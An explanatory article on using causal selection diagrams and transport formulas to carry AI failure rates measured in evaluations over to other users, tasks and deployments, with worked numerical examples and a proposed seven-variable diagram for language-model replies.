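# Selection diagrams and transport formulas applied to AI failure rates

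## Why can a measured failure rate be wrong elsewhere?

A failure rate is the probability that a use of an AI model ends in a defined failure, such as a harmful answer or a deleted file, averaged over a stated population of uses. Evaluators measure these rates in tests, often before a company releases the model. Most people who read a measured rate want to know how often the model will fail for other users, on other tasks, or inside other software. Selection diagrams and transport formulas are tools for working that out from the measured rate. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced them in 2011 for applying the results of randomized trials in one population to another. A selection diagram is a causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ between two populations. A transport formula is a calculation, permitted by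 the diagram, that uses results from one population to find the result in the other.

### A rate is an average over a mix

Take an invented case. A model answers tax questions, and it fails on 1% of routine questions and 20% of unusual ones. The evaluator's test contains 90% routine questions, so the measured failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

An accounting firm then deploys the model. Only 40% of its clients' questions are routine, and the rate there is

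0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%.

The same model handles each kind of question exactly as well as before, yet its failure rate has more than quadrupled. A change of mix can also reverse a comparison between models. A rival that fails on 3% of routine and 10% of unusual questions does worse than the first model in the test, where it fails on 3.7% of questions overall, but better at the firm, where it fails on 7.2%.

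Write Y = 1 for a failure and z for the kind of request. Then the general form is

P(Y=1) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | z) P(z),

which means: take the failure rate for each kind of request, weight it by how common that kind is, and add up. The weights belong to the population, and a test has its own.

Developers often weight tests toward hard cases on purpose, because easy tests stop distinguishing between good models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the last reply, and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. These two sets of results average over very different conversations. The skew can also be accidental. Truong and Koyejo's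 Stanford textbook, *AI Measurement Science* (2026), describes a mathematics benchmark with too much algebra and too little combinatorics or number theory, which overstates a model's accuracy on the harder mix of problems found in use. In fairness research, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that an ideal predictor can carry over to every subgroup while its average performance still changes with who is in the data.

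The source population is the users, tasks and settings in which the evaluator measured the rate. The target population is the ones for which someone wants to know the rate, and a star marks target quantities. In the tax example, P(routine) is 90% and P*(routine) is 40%.

Reweighting corrects for a changed mix of requests, but not for a changed failure rate within one kind of request. Suppose the firm's software feeds the model an outdated tax table, so that it now fails on 5% of routine questions. The overall rate would rise to 6.5% even if the mix were exactly the same as in the test. *AI Measurement Science* calls a changed mix covariate shift and a changed relation between request and outcome concept drift, and says that under concept drift no reweighting of the source data recovers the target figure. An evaluator cannot tell from the overall rate which has happened, because a firm with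 a working tax table whose clients asked unusual questions 29% of the time would also see 6.5%.

### Causal graphs

To separate such cases, an evaluator has to write down which variables cause which, and the standard way to do this is with a structural causal model. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines the model as a set of background variables that the analyst leaves unexplained, a probability distribution over them, and a function for each remaining variable that determines its value from its causes.

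Consider a service that runs a large and a small language model and routes each request to one of them. Let Z be the request's difficulty, M the model that answers, and Y whether that model fails. The u terms stand for everything else.

- z = f_Z(u_Z)
- m = f_M(z, u_M)
- y = f_Y(m, z, u_Y)

The causal graph has one arrow for each dependence: Z → M, because the router uses difficulty; Z → Y, because hard requests fail more often; and M → Y. The analyst can draw it without knowing the functions. Each missing arrow is an assumption. For example, an analyst who leaves time of day out of the function for Y assumes that it makes no difference to failure once the listed causes are fixed.

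For example, a fifth of requests might be hard, and the router might send 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones to the large model.

| Model | Fails on easy requests | Fails on hard requests | Rate in the service's logs | Rate if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2% | 15% | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Small | 3% | 30% | 3.7% | 8.4% |

In the logs, the large model's failure rate is about three times the small model's. The large model fails less often on both easy and hard requests, but it receives most of the hard ones. Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects both which model answers and whether the answer fails.

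The last column needs its own notation, since it describes something the service never did. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines the operator do(x) as deleting the function that normally sets X, putting the constant x in its place and leaving every other function alone. For the router, do(M = large) replaces the second equation with m = large. On the graph, that erases the arrow from Z to M. When Z is the only confounder, as here, the two quantities differ only in their weights:

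P(Y=1 | M=m) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | m, z) P(z | m)

P(Y=1 | do(M=m)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | m, z) P(z)

The first line weights by the requests this model received and gives 11.0% for the large model. The second weights by all requests and gives 4.6%.

A mediator sits on the path from cause to effect. Suppose M is a coding agent, A is the number of commands it runs in a session, and Y is whether it fails by deleting something. Then M → A → Y, because an agent that runs more commands has more chances to delete something. An evaluator who compares two agents only across sessions of ten commands each removes the part of the difference that comes from the number of commands. This can be a sensible way to study why one agent is worse, but it is the wrong way to predict how often that agent will fail in use, because deployed agents can still differ in how many commands they run.

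A collider is a variable on a path where two arrows meet, and selecting on it can mislead. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of two independent coins. Once a witness reports that at least one shows tails, the coins become dependent, because learning that one shows heads means the other must show tails. The same thing can happen with test sets. Suppose an old model fails whenever a request is hard or its wording is adversarial, that each is true of 10% of requests, and that the two are independent. A developer collects the old model's failures as a test for the new one. Every plainly worded request in the test set is hard, compared with 10% in ordinary traffic, because the old model failed on plainly worded requests only when they were hard. The adversarial requests are still hard only 10% of the time. Anyone who compares plain and adversarial requests within this set to measure how wording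 affects the new model will therefore mix up the effects of wording and difficulty.

Developers sometimes build tests from earlier failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a set of challenging conversations built this way, and a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse the jailbreak prompts less often than Astra, which OpenAI says it expected because the prompts targeted earlier models. Part of the gap between Astra and the older models may therefore come from how the prompts were written.

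The d-separation rule covers all these cases. With it, an analyst can determine from the graph alone which variables are independent given others. A set of variables blocks a path between two others if the path contains a member of the set that is not a collider on that path, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set in every probability distribution that fits the graph.

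Take a test in which the evaluator chooses the model. The user's expertise E shapes the request Z, and request and model together produce the failure:

E → Z → Y ← M

Holding Z fixed blocks the path from E to Y. If the graph is right, experts and novices who send the same request get the same failure rate, so the evaluator can ignore expertise once the requests are known. Expertise and model are also independent, because the path between them meets a collider at Y. But they may be associated in a database that contains only failures, where experts' entries may come disproportionately from one model and novices' from another even though nobody assigned models by expertise. A database of outputs that a classifier has flagged has the same problem, because the flag is a descendant of the failure.

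### The evaluator's question

With this notation the evaluator's question is short:

P*(Y=1 | do(M=m))

The quantity of interest is the probability of failure in the target population if someone deployed model m there. It requires the do-operator because the evaluator, or the company that reads the evaluation, sets the model. Before release there is no target traffic for m to condition on, and once there is, users and routers have chosen who gets which model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns experiments that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others, makes a similar point about organizations. The people who adopt AI may be more motivated than their colleagues, so the organization may see better work that AI did not cause.

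In a test, the evaluator runs the model on every prompt in the set, so no hidden router decides which prompts it gets. The result directly estimates P(Y=1 | do(M=m)) for the test population, but the quantity we need is P*(Y=1 | do(M=m)), where the star marks the target population. Logs from the target come from the right population, but they record whatever models people happened to use. Transport combines the two kinds of evidence to estimate the starred quantity.

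Pearl and Bareinboim's opening example does this with a medical-style trial. Researchers randomize a treatment in Los Angeles and estimate its effect in each age group. New York's population is older. If the age-specific effects are the same in both cities, the effect in New York is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

with the effects from the Los Angeles trial and the age distribution from New York. Put question type for age and model for treatment, and this is the calculation that gave 12.4% for the accounting firm.

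Demographers have called this arithmetic standardization for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim added the question of what justifies assuming that the group-specific effects are the same in both places. Suppose the trial had recorded language proficiency, which is correlated with age but does not affect the outcome, but not age itself, and that proficiency differs between the cities. The Los Angeles result holds in New York without adjustment if New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos and acquire their language skills younger, but it may not if New Yorkers are older. Data on proficiency, treatment and outcome cannot distinguish these explanations, so choosing the right formula requires knowing why the populations differ.

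If a model's training data contained the test items, the model may fail less often on them than on fresh items of the same kind. The measured rate for that kind of item is then too low to use in other settings, even if the items there have the same label.

### Threats and licenses

Researchers call this the problem of external validity. In 1963, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley asked to what populations, settings, treatments and measurements a finding generalizes. In *External Validity and Transportability* (2011), Pearl and Bareinboim objected that the literature had answered mainly with "threats", verbal accounts of what can go wrong. They wanted "licensing assumptions", formal conditions that, if true, would permit transferring a finding to a new setting.

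Their 2014 paper attributes the imbalance largely to researchers' incentives. Researchers look careful when they list threats, but they seem to endorse any assumption they state, and a more exact assumption is easier to attack. They therefore prefer, as Pearl and Bareinboim put it, to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Assumptions are also technically harder to state. Plain English is enough to describe a threat, but an assumption about two populations needs a language for stating where they differ, and causal graphs had only recently supplied one. The complaint was that such conditions were rare, but the paper credits an exception, work by Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele on using trials of one version of a treatment to predict the effect of another.

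In the basic setting, two populations have the same variables and the same graph, and their mechanisms differ only at a known set of points, which the selection nodes mark. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) still describes this setting as the standard one.

Much writing on AI evaluation still follows the older tradition. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), which tests how code-writing models cope with changes to programming libraries, notes that its eight Python libraries come from data science and machine learning and that its findings may not fully generalize to other domains and languages. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that clean datasets may understate how vulnerable models are to messy real inputs, but says the results still provide a useful lower bound. This holds only if real inputs cause failures at least as often as the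 test's inputs do, an assumption the paper leaves mostly unstated. The guidelines for randomized trials recommend that each study name the population, task, organization and AI system its findings should cover, and the evidence that would extend them. An evaluator who followed this advice would know where the measured rate applies, but would still have no way to calculate the rate elsewhere.

For the tax model, a threat would be that the firm's clients may differ from the people in the test. This is true, but it isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. A license would be the claim that, for each type of question, the model fails as often at the firm as it did in the test. Combining that claim with the firm's mix of questions gives a rate of 12.4%. The license may be false, but an evaluator can check it. With the outdated tax table in place, 300 routine questions sent through the firm's own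 software would produce about 15 failures, rather than the 3 expected under the license.

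## What is a selection diagram, and when does it permit transport?

An analyst can assert a license like the one for the tax model, or derive it from assumptions about which mechanisms the two populations share. To derive it with a selection diagram, the analyst draws the causal graph, marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations, and uses d-separation to determine which results carry over.

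### The definition

Pearl and Bareinboim start from two structural causal models, M for the source and M* for the target, with the same variables and the same graph. Write f_i for the function that sets the variable V_i, and U_i for its background factors. The selection diagram D contains

1. every arrow of the shared graph, and
2. an extra arrow S_i → V_i wherever the function might differ between the populations (f_i ≠ f_i*) or the background factors might have a different distribution (P(U_i) ≠ P*(U_i)).

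The extra variable S_i is a selection node, which appears in diagrams as a square. It works like a switch. At the setting s* the model describes the target, and otherwise it describes the source, so

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*).

This turns a question about two populations into a question about independence in one graph, which the analyst can answer using d-separation. The analyst doesn't need to know what a selection node consists of. In the Los Angeles and New York example, the selection node pointing to age stands for whatever makes New York's population older.

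A node marks a difference in mechanism, which is narrower than a difference in distribution. A drug's side effect might be more common in New York than in Los Angeles only because New Yorkers are older. The side effect then gets no node of its own, because people of the same age react alike in both cities. In the tax example, question type gets a node because clients ask more unusual questions, and failure gets a node because the tax table is outdated.

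The word "might" in the definition means that suspicion is enough to add a node. An unnecessary node reduces the number of conclusions the analyst can draw but never makes one false. Leaving out a node that belongs in the diagram is dangerous because it can lead to a false conclusion.

The source and target populations must share a graph, but an arrow in it can have no effect in one of them, because a function can ignore one of its inputs. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, give the case of a treatment X that affects the outcome Y in the source population but not in the target. The diagram is X → Y ← S, where S turns off the influence of X. The method fails if cause and effect are reversed between the populations, because the combined graph would then contain a loop.

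Statisticians also use "selection" for studies that enroll some people more readily than others. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, distinguish the two uses by the direction of the arrows at the selection node. The arrows point out of the node in a selection diagram, but into it in sample selection, because people's characteristics determine whether they enter the sample. The earlier test set made from an old model's failures is an example of sample selection.

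### A missing node is an assumption

If a variable has no selection node, the analyst is assuming that its mechanism is the same in both populations. These assumptions are the substantive claims in a selection diagram. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, compare missing nodes to the missing arrows of an ordinary causal graph, which rule out direct effects. Scelo, Zugna and colleagues (2024), in *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting*, warn epidemiologists that each missing node is a strong assumption.

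A selection diagram is worth drawing when some variables have selection nodes and others don't. If every variable has one, the populations might have no mechanism in common, and the source experiment is useless. Every result carries over unchanged if there are no selection nodes.

Pearl and Bareinboim admit that placing selection nodes takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one population. The analyst has to know what causes the outcome, and also that those causes work the same way where the experiment wasn't run. They answer that nobody can justify transferring a finding without such knowledge, whether or not they write it down. I think this is right, but it only justifies stating the assumptions and gives no reason to believe any particular one.

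### When group-specific results carry over

Let X be the treatment, Y the outcome, and Z a set of other variables that the researchers recorded, such as age. We want to know when people with the same Z respond to the treatment in the same way in both populations. The condition is called s-admissibility. A set Z is s-admissible if

(Y ⊥ S | Z, X) in D_X̄.

Here ⊥ means "is independent of", S is the set of all selection nodes, and D_X̄ is the selection diagram without the arrows into X, which the do-operator removes. To check the condition, the analyst deletes those arrows and sees whether Z and X together block every path from a selection node to Y.

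If Z is s-admissible, then

P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z).

The proof uses Rule 1 of the do-calculus, Pearl's set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. Under Rule 1, an analyst may drop an observed variable T from P(y | do(x), z, t) if Z and X d-separate T from Y in the graph without arrows into X. The reason is that do(x) creates a new model with exactly that graph, and d-separation implies independence in the new model as it does in any other. Put S in the place of T, and the proof takes two steps:

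- P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z, s*), because setting the switch to s* gives the target population.
- P(y | do(x), z, s*) = P(y | do(x), z), by Rule 1, because Z is s-admissible.

The final expression does not contain s*, so researchers can estimate it from the source experiment alone.

### The transport formula

Usually people want the rate for the whole target population, and getting there from the group-specific rates takes three more lines:

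- P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)), which just averages over the groups.
- = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)), because Z is s-admissible.
- = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), because the treatment does not affect Z.

The last step applies Rule 3, which lets an analyst drop an action that has no influence on the variable in question. For example, giving everyone in New York a drug does not change their ages. If Z is something the treatment affects, such as blood pressure, the last step fails and the weights need separate work, which a later section covers.

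The result is the same weighted average that gave 12.4% for the accounting firm. The derivation adds the conditions under which it is correct: Z must be s-admissible, and X must not affect Z. Only the weights come from the target, so nobody there has to run an experiment or even record an outcome.

Scelo and colleagues illustrate this division of labor with real records. Their source was about 4,000 births in the Italian region of Piedmont to mothers who had signed up online, 64% of whom were highly educated. Their target was the region's births in 2019, for which 30% of the mothers were highly educated. They simulated a treatment and an outcome among the volunteers, and took the target's mix of education, age and number of earlier births from the official birth register.

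Sometimes no such register exists. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* points out that an analyst without data from the target cannot evaluate the formula, even when the diagram shows that it is valid.

### Age

In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, Z is age. Older people seek treatment more often, and age also affects the outcome, so the graph contains Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The cities differ only in their age distributions, so the graph has one selection node, with S → Z. X and Y may also have hidden common causes. For example, people who worry about their health might both seek treatment and look after themselves in other ways.

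Deleting the arrows into X removes Z → X and the influence of the hidden common causes on X. The only remaining path that could carry a difference from S to Y is S → Z → Y, and holding age fixed blocks it. Age is therefore s-admissible, and the formula applies. The hidden common causes would have made it hard to learn the effect from New York's own patients, but they don't bias the effects used here, which come from a randomized trial.

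For example, suppose researchers in a Los Angeles trial give people a drug and record who suffers a side effect. They divide the participants into two equal groups. The side effect occurs in 15% of group 1 and 25% of group 2, for an average of 20%. Nobody in New York has taken the drug yet, but according to a survey, 70% of New Yorkers belong to group 2.

If group 2 is the older half of the participants, the rate to expect in New York is

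0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 25% = 22%.

### Language skill

Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and group 2 is the people with high skill. Skill has no effect on the treatment or the outcome, but older people tend to have more of it. The graph has arrows from age (A) to X, Y and Z, and an arrow from X to Y.

Suppose first that the cities have the same mix of ages and that New Yorkers acquire their language skills younger, perhaps because their schools are better. The selection node then points at skill. After the analyst deletes the arrows into X, the only path from S to Y is

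S → Z ← A → Y.

Z is a collider here, so the path is blocked unless we condition on Z. The empty set is therefore s-admissible, and the correct rate for New York is the Los Angeles average, 20%. Reweighting by skill would incorrectly give 22%.

The error comes from the hidden ages. Suppose half the people in each city are older, and the drug causes the side effect in 30% of older people and 10% of younger people. In Los Angeles, three-quarters of the older people and one-quarter of the younger people have high skill, which produces the 25% and 15% that the trial found. In New York, 90% of the older people and 50% of the younger people have high skill, which makes 70% overall, as in the survey. But a New Yorker with high skill is less likely to be older than an Angeleno with high skill, and so is less likely to have the side effect. The rates in New York are 22.9% for high skill and 13.3%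 for low skill. Both are lower than in Los Angeles, but their weighted average is still 20%.

Pearl and Bareinboim write the skill-specific result as

P*(y | do(x), z) = Σ_age P(y | do(x), age) P*(age | z).

The response at each age is the same in both cities, but the mix of ages at a given level of skill differs. The average from Los Angeles therefore also applies to the other city, but the rate for each level of skill does not.

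The survey result has another possible explanation, which is that New York really is older. Suppose skill depends on age exactly as it does in Los Angeles, but 90% of New Yorkers are older. The share with high skill is again 70%. The rate of side effects is now

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%.

In this diagram, the selection node points to age, and adjusting for skill leaves the path S → A → Y open. Reweighting by skill gives 22%, which corrects only a quarter of the error.

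| What the groups record | Where the cities differ | Correct rate in New York | Rate after reweighting by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Age | 22% | 22% |
| Language skill | How people acquire skill | 20% | 22% |
| Language skill | Age, which nobody recorded | 28% | 22% |

In every row, the researchers see the same trial, with rates of 15% and 25%, and the same survey, with 70% of people in group 2, so they can't use these data to choose between the rows.

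Formally, Pearl and Bareinboim call a result transportable if every model that fits the diagram and the available data gives the same value for it. The result in the last row does not meet this definition. If skill had corresponded perfectly to age in both cities, the trial data would imply a rate of 25% for older people and 15% for younger people, and the survey would imply that 70% of New Yorkers were older. The correct rate would then be 22%. Two models with the same diagram and data give 28% and 22%, so no formula could be right for both.

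Pearl (2015), in *Generalizing Experimental Findings*, concludes from the example that researchers cannot handle differences between populations just by finding the variables whose distributions differ and balancing them. Survey researchers routinely reweight samples to match a population's known characteristics, but Pearl argues that for transport those characteristics must also be s-admissible.

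### A hidden common cause

Language skill fails as an adjustment variable because it is only a proxy, but a variable that affects the outcome can also fail. Hünermund and Bareinboim discuss a tutoring program for struggling third and fourth graders in two Indian cities, Vadodara and Mumbai. The program raised mathematics scores by similar amounts in both cities but raised language scores less in Mumbai, where children already read better.

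Suppose researchers had run the experiment only in Vadodara and wanted to predict the result in Mumbai. Families in Mumbai have higher incomes, and income affects how well children do at school. The diagram has the same form as the one for age, with income as Z and a selection node pointing at it. The researchers would weight the Vadodara result at each income level by the share of Mumbai families at that level.

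Now add one hidden factor that affects both income and achievement, such as the parents' own education. Income becomes a collider on the path

S → income ← parents' education → achievement,

and holding income fixed opens the path. In concrete terms, if Mumbai pays higher wages at every level of education, then a family that is poor in Mumbai probably has less educated parents than an equally poor family in Vadodara. Their children may respond to tutoring differently. Income is no longer s-admissible. If the researchers leave income alone, the path S → income → achievement stays open, so the empty set is not s-admissible either. Hünermund and Bareinboim note that in this diagram no other formula works.

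The simple diagram has no selection node at achievement, which implies that children from equally rich families benefit equally from tutoring in the two cities. That assumption is debatable, because Hünermund and Bareinboim also report that Mumbai's schools were better equipped. An analyst who thinks equipment affects how much children gain from tutoring should add it to the graph with its own selection node and adjust for it too.

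### Direct transport

A result is directly transportable if it is the same in both populations, so that nobody needs to adjust anything. For the average result, the test is whether

(Y ⊥ S | X) in D_X̄,

which is to say that the empty set is s-admissible. Language skill passed this test when the cities differed only in how people acquire it.

The economist Charles Manski calls an experiment externally valid if its outcomes have the same distribution as those of an actual program would. Pearl and Bareinboim object that this definition doesn't allow for correcting the results. By that standard, the Los Angeles trial is invalid for a city with an older population, even though a survey of residents' ages is enough to correct the trial's result.

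A selection node that points only at the treatment also permits direct transport, and the analyst can ignore it. Suppose doctors in New York prescribe a drug more readily than doctors in Los Angeles, so the diagram has S → X. Deleting the arrows into X disconnects S from the rest of the diagram. S affects only how people come to take the drug, and the experiment replaced that process with random assignment.

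This holds only for quantities with a do-operator. In the earlier example, a service routes each request to a large or a small language model. The large model failed on 11.0% of the requests it received, and would have failed on 4.6% if it had answered every request. If a second service gets the same mix of requests but sends the large model all of the hard ones and none of the easy ones, its logs will show the large model failing 15% of the time, but the model would still fail on 4.6% if it answered every request.

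The same reasoning applies to a node that reaches the outcome only through the treatment, for example by changing the price of the drug. It does not apply to a node at age, since age also affects the outcome in other ways. Scelo and colleagues point out that if the populations differ only in who gets treated, and researchers have estimated the effect correctly in the source, they do not need target data on variables that affect both treatment and outcome. This is useful because population registers often lack those data.

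The treatment itself must be the same in both places. A node at X allows for differences in who takes the drug, but a different formulation sold under the same name is a different drug. Scelo and colleagues list this requirement as a separate assumption, which matters just as much for AI models that change while keeping their names.

Differences between treatments are easier to transport than rates. If a drug adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk of a side effect, then it adds 5 points in New York, and we don't need to know the ages of people there. Pearl and Bareinboim mention that assumptions of this kind permit more transport than the diagram alone, which allows any variable to change the size of the effect. These assumptions help less with failure rates, because an accounting firm that knows one model fails 5 points more often than another still doesn't know how often either will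 fail.

### Trivial transport

A result is trivially transportable if researchers can work it out from the target's own data and causal graph. The simplest case is

X → Y ← S,

with no hidden common cause of X and Y. The node at the outcome means that the source experiment may be no guide at all. But nothing confounds treatment and outcome in the target, so researchers can look at the people there who took the treatment and see what happened to them:

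P*(y | do(x)) = P*(y | x).

This method works only if people in the target are already using the treatment and someone is recording the outcomes. In the drug example, no New Yorker had taken the drug, so the method could not be used. An AI developer is in the same position before release. Hidden common causes can also rule out the method. If X and Y have one in this diagram, the result is not transportable at all, and Pearl and Bareinboim identify the resulting diagram as the smallest for which this is true.

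Bareinboim and Pearl also use direct and trivial transport to handle harder problems. They break each problem into pieces, some of which carry over unchanged from the source, while the others can be estimated in the target.

### Can data show where the nodes belong?

Data mostly cannot show whether s-admissibility holds. The table of side effects had three correct answers for one set of data, and Pearl argues more generally that s-admissibility is a causal condition that the distributions of the recorded variables do not reveal.

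Many economists and epidemiologists do without the diagram and assume directly that, among people with the same Z, the outcome each person would have under treatment is independent of which population they belong to. For variables that the treatment does not affect, this amounts to s-admissibility and leads to the same formula. Pearl argues that the choice between the two approaches still makes a large difference to whether anyone can judge the assumption. The tutoring example supports this. A common cause of income and achievement makes "outcomes are independent of city given income" false, but few people would notice, because the statement sounds reasonable. Once the common cause is in the graph, the open path is easy to find, though the analyst still has to think of the common cause.

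Data from both populations together allow a partial test. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, combine an experiment in the source with ordinary records from the target. Suppose that Z is s-admissible, and that adjusting for Z also removes all confounding between treatment and outcome in the target. Then

P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z).

The left side comes from the experiment and the right side from the records, so researchers can compare them. Lelova and colleagues first give each candidate set a 50% chance of meeting both conditions, because the target's records alone provide no evidence about s-admissibility. They then update that probability based on how well the records predict the experiment's results.

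If the two sides disagree, at least one of the conditions is false, but the comparison does not show which. An s-admissible set can fail the test because of confounding in the target. If the two sides agree, both conditions are probably true, unless two errors cancel, which Lelova and colleagues assume does not happen. The test also needs outcomes from treated people in the target, so it would not have helped with the drug that no New Yorker had taken.

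## How would an evaluator draw the diagram for an AI system?

Data rarely show where selection nodes belong, so an evaluator has to place them using knowledge of how each variable is produced. For AI systems, part of that knowledge is unusually good because one of the mechanisms is software that anyone with access can copy and run. The new diagram below applies Pearl and Bareinboim's definition to a language model answering a user. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so each arrow needs its own argument.

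### Seven variables

Take a single reply as the unit. The variables are

- E, the user's traits, such as expertise and language;
- T, the task the user wants done;
- C, the deployment context, meaning the system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the product), tools, interface and filters around the model;
- W, the full input, meaning everything the model receives before it replies, including the system prompt, earlier conversation, files and tool results;
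- M, the model, meaning one set of weights together with its decoding settings, the rules for picking each word from the probabilities that the weights produce;
- R, the reply;
- Y, which is 1 if the reply is a failure.

Each has a function, with u terms for whatever the graph leaves out:

- e = f_E(u_E)
- t = f_T(e, u_T)
- c = f_C(e, t, u_C)
- w = f_W(e, t, c, u_W)
- m = f_M(c, w, u_M)
- r = f_R(m, w, u_R)
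- y = f_Y(w, r)

Users' traits affect their tasks, because a tax lawyer has different questions from a student with a first job. Traits and tasks both affect the context, because people choose which product to open. The lawyer may subscribe to a legal research tool, and someone with 300 receipts to sort will look for a program that accepts files. All three affect the full input. The lawyer and the student word the same question differently, and the product adds its own instructions and documents to whatever they type. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) counts conversation history, retrieved documents and user metadata as context, alongside the raw text.

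The arrows into M describe how a product picks a model. The accounting firm's software might always call the same model, or a router might choose one after reading the input. The evaluator wants the failure rate that would result if someone deployed model m, so they apply the do-operator, which removes these arrows.

The model (M) and the full input (W) together produce the reply. The second arrow has to start at the full input because wording can affect the reply even when the task stays the same. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, report that models can behave quite differently in decision problems with identical payoffs that differ only in presentation. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 conference paper, describes models whose accuracy ranges from near zero to about 90% depending on how the tester formats the questions, whether the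 prompt requests step-by-step reasoning, and the limit on answer length. In the diagram, formatting and the request for reasoning belong to W, while the length limit is one of the settings in M.

Failure depends on both the reply and the input, because "yes, you can deduct that" is correct for one question and wrong for another.

The missing arrows matter more than the ones drawn. No arrow runs directly from E, T or C to R, because the model has access to the user and the product only through its input. If the product adds a stored profile of each user to the prompt, that profile is part of W. No arrow runs from E, T or C to Y either, which is a stronger assumption and is false for some kinds of failure.

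### Placing the selection nodes

The evaluator now goes through the functions and considers whether each might differ between test and target.

| Variable | How test and target might differ | Selection node |
|---|---|---|
| User's traits | Contractors write the test's prompts, and clients write the firm's | Yes |
| Task | Similar people bring different problems | Yes |
| Deployment context | The test calls the model directly, and the firm adds instructions and a tax table | Yes |
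| Full input | For the same user, task and product, the test has tidier wording and shorter files | Yes |
| Model | The test runs m on every prompt, and the firm has a router | Yes, but harmless |
| Reply | No difference if the weights and decoding settings are the same | No |
| Failure | No difference if the same rule labels the same input and reply | No |

Five of the seven variables have selection nodes. In most diagrams that would leave little to transport, but here the nodes cost nothing as long as the evaluator conditions on the full input. The node at M drops out, as any node at the treatment does. A difference in tasks can reach failure only along paths such as

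S → T → W → R → Y,

and holding W fixed blocks them. The same is true for differences in users and contexts. W is also a collider, so holding it fixed links its own selection node to the user's traits. But that link leads nowhere, since traits affect failure only through W.

The full input is therefore s-admissible, so the failure rate for each full input carries over even if the evaluator knows nothing about who the firm's clients are or how they write. This result can be wrong only if the diagram should have included a selection node at the reply or at failure.

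### The same input gives the same failure rate

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word from its weights and the full input, and the software picks a word from those probabilities according to the decoding settings. The background term u_R is the random numbers the software uses to pick. A copy of the weights with the same settings is the same function f_R in a test laboratory and at an accounting firm, and random number generators work alike in both places. So the distribution of replies to a given input is the same in both places by construction.

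Add a fixed rule that labels each pair of input and reply, and the proof takes three lines:

- P*(Y=1 | do(m), w) = Σ_r P*(Y=1 | w, r) P*(r | do(m), w), which averages over the possible replies.
- = Σ_r P(Y=1 | w, r) P(r | do(m), w), because the rule and the model are the same in both places.
- = P(Y=1 | do(m), w).

If a model answers an input wrongly in 3% of test runs, it will answer that exact input wrongly 3% of the time at the firm.

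Medical researchers cannot make this argument, because the function that turns a drug into a side effect is a human body, which cannot be copied from one population to another. They have to list the causes of the outcome that they know about and assume that the rest don't differ between populations. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* illustrates this assumption with a model that predicts heart disease from smoking and statin use. The two predictors are s-admissible only if no other cause of heart disease differs between the populations. For a language model, all the causes of the output are known: the weights, the settings, the input and the random numbers.

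This changes the picture of the outdated tax table, which required a selection node at failure in the smaller graph. In the full graph the table is text in W. The model fails on 5% of routine questions with the old table and 1% without it, wherever it runs, so an evaluator can paste the old table into the test prompts and measure the 5% without visiting the firm. If a quarter of the firm's routine questions reach the model with the old table, the rate on routine questions is

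0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%.

Conditioning on the full input is difficult because full inputs are long and almost never repeat. An evaluator who wants to apply Σ_w P(Y=1 | do(m), w) P*(w) will rarely find the firm's inputs in the test set. The evaluator can instead take a random sample of inputs from the target and run the model on them, which is possible because the mechanism is portable. Another option is to group inputs by coarser features, such as a task label, but then the invariance is no longer guaranteed.

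### What breaks the invariance

If M is a product name, the company can replace the weights behind it without telling anyone. Then do(M=m) means different things in the test and at the firm, and the diagram needs a selection node at R. Conditioning on W doesn't block S → R → Y. Different decoding settings cause the same problem, as does quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run and so changes the function slightly. A small change in the weights can cause a large change in the rate of a rare failure, so the evaluator has to measure the effect.

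A filter that blocks requests before they reach the model changes which inputs the model receives, and the diagram already allows for that. A filter that blocks replies matters only if failure is defined as harmful text reaching the user. In that case C has an arrow to Y, and the evaluator has to run the firm's filter in the test or add its settings to the conditioning set.

The rule for what counts as a failure can also differ between test and target. Truong and Koyejo note in *AI Measurement Science* that a benchmark's correct answers go out of date as programming languages and scientific knowledge change. A tax answer that was right last year may be a failure this year, even if the input and reply are the same. An automated judge is another mechanism that might differ. If the same answer harms a novice but not an expert, failure depends on the user, and the full input is no longer s-admissible.

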